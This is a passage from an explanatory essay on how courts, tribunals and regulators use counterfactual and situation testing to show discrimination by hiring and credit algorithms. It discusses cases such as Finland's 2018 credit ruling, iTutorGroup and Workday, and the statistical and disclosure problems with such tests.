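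In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules on racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including universities, saying the underlying statute covers only intentional discrimination. Counterfactual situation testing flagged hundreds of non-white students in the law school data under a rule that never used race, so its findings alone would not support a complaint under the department's new reading.

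State law has moved in the other direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against employees or applicants, so a claimant there doesn't have to show intent. California's regulations on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, treat an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, as relevant evidence, but don't prescribe a particular comparator.

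### Comparisons that reached a tribunal or regulator

The clearest legal use of a flipped comparator is a 2018 decision by Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. A credit company had refused a man a loan for an online purchase after scoring him on facts such as his sex, age, first language and address, without looking at his income or payment history. The company acknowledged that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker, so nobody had to argue about the quality of the comparator. The tribunal found discrimination and prohibited the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000.

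A rejected US applicant ran a similar test without access to the software. According to the EEOC's 2022 complaint against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, she applied again with the same details but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023, so no court ruled on how much the two applications proved. A single pair was informative because the alleged rule was simple and the software applied it every time.

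Bank examiners have long used matched comparators. Under procedures that US banking regulators issued in 2009, examiners can look for the least-qualified white applicant a bank approved, and then for minority applicants it refused who were equally or better qualified. They ask the bank to explain each difference in treatment. This gives the bank specific files to discuss, but the comparison may rest on one unusually lucky applicant. Situation testing depends less on any one applicant because it uses several neighbours from each group.

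Other legal scrutiny of hiring software relies on group outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain and publish yearly bias audits. The audits compare selection or scoring rates by sex, race and combinations of the two. They use no individual comparators, so they can miss differences in treatment that cancel out in the group rates.

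The best-known current case also concerns group disparities. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after applying for more than 100 jobs through its platform and being rejected every time, once in less than an hour. In 2025 a federal court provisionally allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of a nationwide group. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, emphasise that the court described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". In an earlier case against Walmart, the Supreme Court had found no common policy behind the separate decisions of thousands of managers. Software is easier to challenge when a court treats it as one policy, but the court has not yet decided whether Workday's system discriminates.

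### Getting the model and the data

Kim and Eisler argue that existing law is better suited to algorithms than to human decision-makers, because a tester can rerun an algorithm with altered inputs. They attribute the shortage of successful cases to missing information. Applicants often don't know that software assessed them, and they see only their own result.

Kim and Eisler propose letting testers send invented applicants through these systems, which they say requires no change to the substantive law. The Supreme Court has allowed housing testers to sue since 1982, and a federal court held in 2020 that creating fictitious profiles to audit websites did not violate the main US computer-crime statute. Courts would still have to decide whether a tester who never wanted the job had suffered the kind of injury needed to sue.

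Situation testing requires other applicants' records and protected attributes as well as access to the model. US credit rules generally bar lenders from asking about race or sex outside mortgage lending, so a tester may have to guess them from names and addresses, which adds errors to the comparisons. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This provision doesn't give rejected applicants the right to see other people's records.

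### Error rates and repeatable results

The tester also has to use the version of the model that made the disputed decision. Suppliers retrain their models, and a later version may treat the same applicant differently. California's regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which should make it easier to reconstruct the decision.

Kim and Eisler describe algorithmic outputs as deterministic and reproducible, but acknowledge that language models give varying answers. Suppose a language model passes Emily's CV in 60 of 100 runs and the same CV under James's name in 75 of 100. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 28. A single run of each version could easily have shown no difference or favoured Emily. The tester should disclose the number of runs, the settings and any refusals.

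Generated comparators require more disclosure, because the other side needs to check the generator as well as the decision model. For an edited photograph or rewritten CV, the tester needs to disclose the instructions, the software version, the random seeds and every discarded output. Jung and colleagues kept about a third or fewer of their edited pairs. If a claimant's expert discards pairs after seeing how the employer's model scored them, the remaining pairs prove very little.

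US federal judges can exclude an expert's method as unreliable. Under *Daubert* (1993), they consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and whether it has a known error rate. An attribute flip on a fixed model does well on these factors because anyone with the model can repeat it. A counterpart from optimal transport or a causal model does worse because nobody can observe a real person's true counterpart. An expert can only report results from invented data, control tests and alternative generators. These results are useful, but a court should not treat them as an error rate for people like Clara.

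### An interested party's choice of method

Both sides have an incentive to choose a favourable comparison. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter and colleagues warn that companies may design their systems and tests around the fairness measures that suit them best. As a baseline, they propose *conditional demographic disparity*, which checks whether a group makes up a larger share of rejected applicants than of accepted ones, after separating applicants by a chosen factor such as salary.

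The choice of factor can remove the disparity altogether. Suppose a bank treats men and women alike within each salary band.

| Salary band | Women approved | Women refused | Men approved | Men refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24 | 6 | 56 | 14 |
| Low | 14 | 56 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 62 | 38 |

Women make up 62% of refusals and 38% of approvals, a gap of 24 percentage points. Within the high salary band they make up 30% of both, and within the low salary band 70% of both, so the conditional disparity is zero. The bank will want to separate applicants by salary, but a woman who earns less because of past discrimination will object. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers might choose factors that favour them, and recommend publishing the choices so that others can challenge them.

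Publication helps less if the company shows only its final choice. With three reasonable distance functions, four group sizes and two causal graphs, an expert can run 24 versions of a test and present the most favourable one. The other side should be able to see all 24. Better still, the two sides could agree on the features, the distance function and the group size before anyone runs the test. English civil courts can already order both sides to share a single expert, who would have less reason to prefer either result.
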